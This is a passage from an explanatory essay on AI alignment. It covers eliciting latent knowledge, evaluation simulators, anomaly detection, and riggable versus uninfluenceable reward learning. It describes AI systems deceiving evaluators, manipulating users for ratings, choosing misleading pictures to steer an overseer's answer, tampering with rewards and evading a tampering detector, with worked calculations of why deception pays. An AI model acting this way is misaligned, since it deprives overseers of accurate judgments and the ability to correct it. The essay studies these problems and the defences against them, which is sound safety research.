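Another approach is to ask the prediction model what happened. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then rely on its answers in complicated ones.

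Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator looks up the answer in the model's representation of the world. For example, if the model tracks what is at every point in the room, this reporter finds the point where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the footage correctly, and different answers when it misleads them. The reporter was supposed to help the overseer, but training it raises the same problem as choosing between R0 and R1.

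Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world. An honest agent can be wrong, like a football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

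- The training feedback depends only on what the agent does and on facts that the developers can observe.
- The evaluator is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one other situation.
- For all the developers know, training could produce any agent that performs perfectly in the training situations.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, so each question has a clear meaning for both.

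The argument is short. Take an engineer who labels programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right.

1. One possible goal is to say whether the program is correct. Another is to say what the engineer would say. On the training programs, both goals call for the same answers.
2. An agent that always pursues the second goal therefore performs perfectly in training.
3. By the third assumption, training may produce that agent.
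4. A new program contains a fault too subtle for the engineer. The agent calls the program correct, because the engineer would, even if its own model of the program includes the fault.

Better labels can't prevent this, because the labels were already perfect. The first three steps apply to any two goals that coincide in training. Friedl and colleagues prove this general version first, and it also covers CoinRun.

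Mistakes in training make the problem worse if the agent can predict them. A second theorem states that every fully capable agent then becomes an evaluation simulator. A small blind spot can therefore do more harm than a much larger rate of random error. Suppose the engineer mislabels 10% of programs at random. "Faulty" is still the most likely label for a faulty program, so the honest answer matches the label nine times out of ten. If the engineer is instead flawless except for one kind of bug, which they always overlook, the honest answer never matches the label on programs with that bug, and a capable agent learns to call those programs not faulty.

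The first theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, so "impossibility" is a strong word for it. It states that training may produce the evaluation simulator, but gives no probability. The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and real training favours some solutions over others. If the direct translator were simpler to learn, training might find it every time. Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear which reporter ordinary training would find.

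Methods that look at more than behaviour might still work. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from tools that interpret a network's internal workings as a subject for future research. But their fourth assumption probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because an advanced system might divide up the world so differently that nothing in its model corresponds to "the diamond".

### Checking the reason behind a prediction

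The Alignment Research Center, which proposed the vault problem, outlines one method of this kind in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The developers start with situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They look for an explanation of how the network's internal calculations lead it to predict a diamond on screen in these cases. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

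Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video, so the footage doesn't change. The image usually stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same undisturbed object. A model that predicts the swap has to predict the unchanged image in some other way, so the method would flag the plan even though no picture could reveal the swap.

The method is unfinished. The Alignment Research Center doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and thinks finding the explanations may be impossible. A flag would also show only that something is new, as with the unfamiliar frames in "Humans", and someone would still have to decide what it means.

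### How often people approve wrong answers

People can also miss a fact in front of them because they lack time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test it. Correct judgments earned higher pay.

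| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward trained for this task | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Questions, general-purpose reward | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programs | up by 18.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct, but people approved of them more often. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so a majority vote could be wrong even more often than one person.

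The rise after training is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of it to serious bugs. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually couldn't have found the right answer, and the reward model never saw the passage at all. Under those conditions, training could reward almost nothing except a persuasive argument. When they corrected one of the experiments, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward, but they did not repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated reviewers who have no time to read it.

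The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The figures from before RLHF are less affected, since they measure how people judge outputs, whatever produced them. Before RLHF, motivated evaluators in a hurry still approved more than four in ten wrong answers to the questions. None of these figures measure how often an overseer would choose the wrong picture. Pictures may require less reading, but they may also give the overseer less to check.

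### More sensors, direct checks and help for the overseer

A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, and scales under the diamond would expose some fakes. Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but advise against relying on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. They also argue that it would be dangerous to depend on a system if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it. Each new sensor also creates a new candidate, since "the diamond appears on camera and on the scales" fits the data as well as "the diamond is there".

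An agent with separate candidate reward functions has an easier option, which is to look for a situation where they disagree and ask someone to check the vault. If a candidate gives a high score and there is no diamond, that candidate is wrong. The person supplies a fact instead of a preference, and one such fact can be enough, just as one label was enough to choose between the heads of DivDis. Lang and colleagues mention a similar idea, combining a few judgments that are based on full information and hard to get with many that are easy to get. However, if a fake diamond fools the guard who checks, the check can't rule out the candidate that rewards "a guard would report a diamond".

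Sometimes the agent doesn't need to ask a question. As in the work on tampered sensors, it could use the more pessimistic candidate and reward only situations in which the diamond is there and appears on camera. It would lose some reward whenever a camera broke, but that loss seems small. This works only if "diamond there" is among the candidates.

Help for the overseer is safest when it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. A list of the commands the agent ran would show that it had suppressed error messages, and the white lines in the robot's video didn't rely on the robot to report whether it had grasped anything. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the agent about facts they can't see. Questions could cover far more than these aids, but they bring back the problem of the two reporters.

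### Judging later

An overseer can't see some facts because they haven't happened yet. Suppose a maintenance robot can quieten a noisy pump by replacing a worn part or by packing it with grease. A day later, the pump runs quietly and looks the same with either repair, but the greased pump would break down within six months. An overseer who compares the repairs on the first day has to guess which will last, and if they assume a quiet pump is healthy, they may prefer grease, the cheaper repair. In the theory of partial observation, the following months are another part of $s$ that the overseer can't see.

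The obvious remedy is to wait six months and then show the overseer both pumps. The overseer can then judge the result instead of forecasting it, but this is slow. If each question depends on the answer to the last, three questions take a year and a half, and the agent needs a prudent policy in the meantime. A simulator could produce the later pictures at once, but the overseer would then be relying on the simulator's forecast instead of their own.

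Waiting also doesn't help the overseer distinguish goals that produce the same results throughout the wait. "Keep the pump running for six months" and "keep the pump running" lead to the same picture on the chosen day, even if one of the pumps fails in the seventh month. In the vault example, waiting helps only if something eventually exposes the fake, such as an attempt to sell the diamond.

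## When the agent can influence the answer

An overseer can also pick the wrong candidate because the agent steered them towards it. The overseer's answer determines which reward function the agent will try to maximise. If the agent has some control over that answer through the pictures it shows, it may steer the overseer towards the reward function that is easier to satisfy.

Suppose an agent can reach the right end of every new level, which earns 1.0 under R0, but can reach the coin in only 70% of levels, which earns an average of 0.7 under R1. The overseer wants the coin. A fair pair of pictures gets the answer R1 with probability 0.9. A misleading pair, perhaps with a monster next to the coin, gets the answer R0 with probability 0.8. If the agent's score is whatever it earns under the chosen reward function, it can expect

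$$\text{fair: } 0.9\times0.7+0.1\times1.0=0.73$$

$$\text{misleading: } 0.2\times0.7+0.8\times1.0=0.94$$

The misleading pair is better for the agent and much worse for the overseer. If an agent pursuing R0 still hits the coin by accident in 20% of levels, the overseer gets the coin in 65% of levels after the fair pair and in 30% of levels after the misleading one.

A training or planning process that selects pictures according to the final score is enough to produce deception, even if the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone.

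### Evidence from language models

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained on the ratings of simulated users learned to manipulate or deceive those users when this brought better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Attempts to prevent this worked in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

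The users were simulated, and the researchers call some of their settings unrealistic. The results therefore show that training can find such strategies when they are rewarded, but not how often real people would reward them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a finding by Shen and colleagues that agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least for a short time. Those agents had their incentives from the start, so the finding is evidence that agents can influence people, but not that they learn to do so from feedback.

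### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general theory of agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. A history $h$ is the full record of what the agent did and observed, including the pictures and the answer. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ at the end of that history. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is

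$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if the agent can't change what this average will be on expectation. Formally, with $\xi$ for the agent's initial beliefs about its environment, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$, and the same must hold from any later point in the history onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable. In the example, the fair pair gives an average of 0.1 R0 + 0.9 R1 and the misleading pair gives 0.8 R0 + 0.2 R1, so the process is riggable.

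A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment, including the overseer and what they want, and let $\eta$ be a rule that gives each reward function a probability in each environment. Then

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

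The paper illustrates the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. A child whose goal is to be a banker gets 10 points for becoming one, while a child whose goal is to be a doctor gets only 1 point for becoming one.

| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | none | uninfluenceable |
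| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | none on average, but it decides the career if they disagree | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | it decides the career | riggable |

In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested comparing uninfluenceable and unriggable learning to treatment effects. Uninfluenceable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while unriggable learning is like one that may help some patients and harm others but whose effects average to zero.

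Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

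Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. Both processes lead to the same best behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the uninfluenceable process may learn reward functions that nobody proposed. For the child with independent parents, one such function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

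### Accepting a loss under every candidate

A riggable agent may give up reward to get the answer it prefers. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right, and knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 points for becoming a banker is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. This choice loses the child a point under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. The CoinRun agent would likewise give up as much as 0.21 points, the difference between 0.94 and 0.73, to stage the misleading pictures.

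The paper calls this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the process could select. The best policy for an unriggable process never does this. The best policy for a riggable process doesn't always do it, but it would under some relabelling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages. Whether an agent with a riggable process sacrifices reward therefore depends on which reward functions are assigned to which answers.

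The agent behaved oddly in two other ways in tests on a small grid. It could collect money to earn the banker's reward or a stethoscope to earn the doctor's, and it lost 0.1 points with each step. Even when it knew that the mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her before collecting the money, since only her actual answer could change its goal. It therefore scored 9.5 points instead of 9.9.

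When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Until it asked, it gave each reward function a weight of one half, so it expected 4.9 points from taking the money. It earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. An agent in CoinRun could avoid a fair question for the same reason if it could score more than 0.73 on the average of R0 and R1.

### Treating the answer as evidence

These incentives disappear if the agent assumes that the overseer already wants R0 or R1, and that the answer is only evidence about which. The agent also has to account for how its pictures affect the answer.

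Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to R0 and R1. With the fair pair, an overseer has a 90% chance of picking the reward function they want. With the misleading pair, they have an 80% chance of picking R0, whichever one they want. An agent that pursues the wrong candidate earns 0.2.

| Pictures | Expected score if the answer sets the goal | Expected score if the answer is evidence |
|---|---|---|
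| Fair pair | 0.85 | 0.785 |
| Misleading pair | 0.94 | 0.60 |

In the last column, if the overseer answers R0 to the fair pair, R0 becomes 90% likely, and pursuing it is worth 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If the overseer answers R1, pursuing R1 is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 0.785. The agent learns nothing from the misleading pair, because both kinds of overseer respond to it in the same way. The agent stays at even odds, and its better option is to pursue R0, which is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

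The agent cannot make R0 more likely on average through its choice of pictures. The fair pair raises R0's probability to 90% half the time and lowers it to 10% the other half, which averages to the original 50%. The learning process is uninfluenceable because the overseer's preference was already fixed before the question was asked.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this direct learning and shows that such an agent would influence the overseer's answers only to make them more informative. This assumes that the answers affect the world only through the agent's own actions, carry no other useful information, and don't themselves change the rewards. Even then, the agent might seek information in ways nobody wants, for example by interrogating the overseer forcefully.

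A simpler rule is to start at even odds and then believe whatever the overseer says. This can look like direct learning, but it lacks direct learning's protection against rigging, because the agent gives an answer the same weight no matter how it obtained it.

Agents that share the overseer's goal can also have good reasons to change what the overseer sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who must choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. Her assistant will later choose many machines for her, so it wants to know whether she prefers ones with graphics processors. It can find out by making one computer look like a graphics machine and seeing which she picks. This reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preference.

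Another reason is human error. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A full manual lists the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the user earns an average of 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because the manual sometimes shows that the settings differ by only 1 point, which makes a mistake more likely. In CoinRun, an agent might similarly remove a distracting monster from a picture. Developers who saw only that the agent edits its pictures couldn't tell whether it was helping or misleading the overseer.

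### When the model of the overseer is wrong

Direct learning protects the overseer only if the agent knows how its pictures affect them. Suppose the agent shows the misleading pair but thinks the pair is fair. It gets the answer R0 80% of the time, and its belief in R0 is 90% after that answer and 10% after the other. Its average belief in R0 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, although the overseers are still evenly divided.

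An agent that plans with this mistaken model thinks the two pairs are equally good, so it may choose the misleading one only by accident. An agent that learns from experience which questions lead to high estimated scores is more likely to choose it. Its average estimate would be 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.87 after the misleading pair and 0.785 after the fair one, so it would learn to mislead, even though its real average score would then be 0.57.

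More answers alone won't correct the model. To learn how often a pair of pictures misleads people, the agent would have to compare their answers with what they want, which it never observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the designer has to specify this part of the model. The common noisy-choice model doesn't describe answers that the agent has tampered with. Developers could measure how often pictures mislead volunteers who have been assigned a goal, the method Ghosal and colleagues used to estimate β, but only for the kinds of picture they think to test.

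*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the same weakness in a related setting, where an agent lets a human switch it off because the human's decision is evidence about the agent's true goal. The agent has less reason to defer if it is overconfident or the human is irrational.

One alternative is to ask what the overseer would have said if the agent had not been involved. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward function written on a note in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that function. One told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. One told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on can still write a note, but gains nothing by doing so.

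In CoinRun, the goal could be whichever candidate the overseer would have picked after seeing pictures chosen by a fixed program. The agent then needs no model of how the overseer's answers relate to what the overseer wants. But it does need to predict which candidate the overseer would have picked, and any mistake the overseer would have made with those pictures carries over into the agent's goal.

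*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method that works even if the agent doesn't care what the overseer wants. An agent that already pursues R0 has a strong reason to mislead an overseer who wants R1, because the overseer may replace R0. Measured by R0, the fair pair is worth 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 and the misleading pair 0.84. Hudson lets the agent refuse any change of goal without penalty. The agent's reward for an action is then the reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for agreeing to accept changes.

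Both pairs are now worth 1.0 plus the bonus, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to produce misleading pictures. The agent earns the bonus whether or not a change arrives, because a bonus for each change would give it a reason to provoke changes. The method worked in small grid worlds, and a version that only changed the instructions to language models made the models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But the method doesn't discourage misleading pictures that the agent can produce without giving up reward.

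### Letting a separate process choose the pictures

A simpler safeguard is to give the agent no influence over the question. A fixed program selects the pictures, for example the pair with the largest score difference, and nothing that learns from the final score can affect the selection. The program may still select a misleading pair by accident, but it has no tendency to select the pair that favours the easier goal.

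The closest tested method is decoupled approval, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It takes the first and asks for a rating of the second, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose the overseer rates a useful action at 3 and a tampering action at 1, but tampering adds 5 points to any rating given at that step. An ordinary agent receives 3 for the useful action and 6 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, both ratings rise by an average of 2.5, to 5.5 and 3.5, so the useful action still leads by 2 points.

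In a simulated apple-collecting task, a standard agent tampered with its rewards in 78% of episodes. An agent trained on ratings of single actions did so in 18%. The decoupled version of that agent did so in 6%, the same rate as an agent trained on rewards it couldn't tamper with. Adding a tampering detector to the standard agent didn't help, because the agent learned to evade it. A program supplied the ratings, so the experiment didn't test human judgment.

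The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts all ratings at a step by the same amount. This could describe an overseer whom the agent has put in a generous mood, but not a misleading pair of pictures, which favours one answer over the other. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption leaves out many realistic kinds of tampering. When the human chooses between pictures, the developers have to keep the selection of those pictures separate from the agent's training.

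CoinRun had much of this separation, though apparently not by design. The agent collected its images before training on either R0 or R1. There were no more questions after the human's one answer, and nothing in the agent's retraining rewarded it for getting one answer rather than the other.

In the CoinRun paper by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent itself presents the two images, and its exploration determines which ones are available. This was harmless while the agent had nothing to gain from the answer. But in a second round, an agent already trained on R0 might explore in a way that avoids images of coins in the middle of a level, if its training gave it any reason to keep R0.

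Developers could also bring the incentive back themselves by trying several programs for choosing pictures and keeping the one that leads to the highest score under the selected reward function. In the example, they would keep the misleading program because it leads to a score of 0.94 rather than 0.73. To avoid this, they would have to compare the programs by how often overseers with a known goal pick the right candidate.
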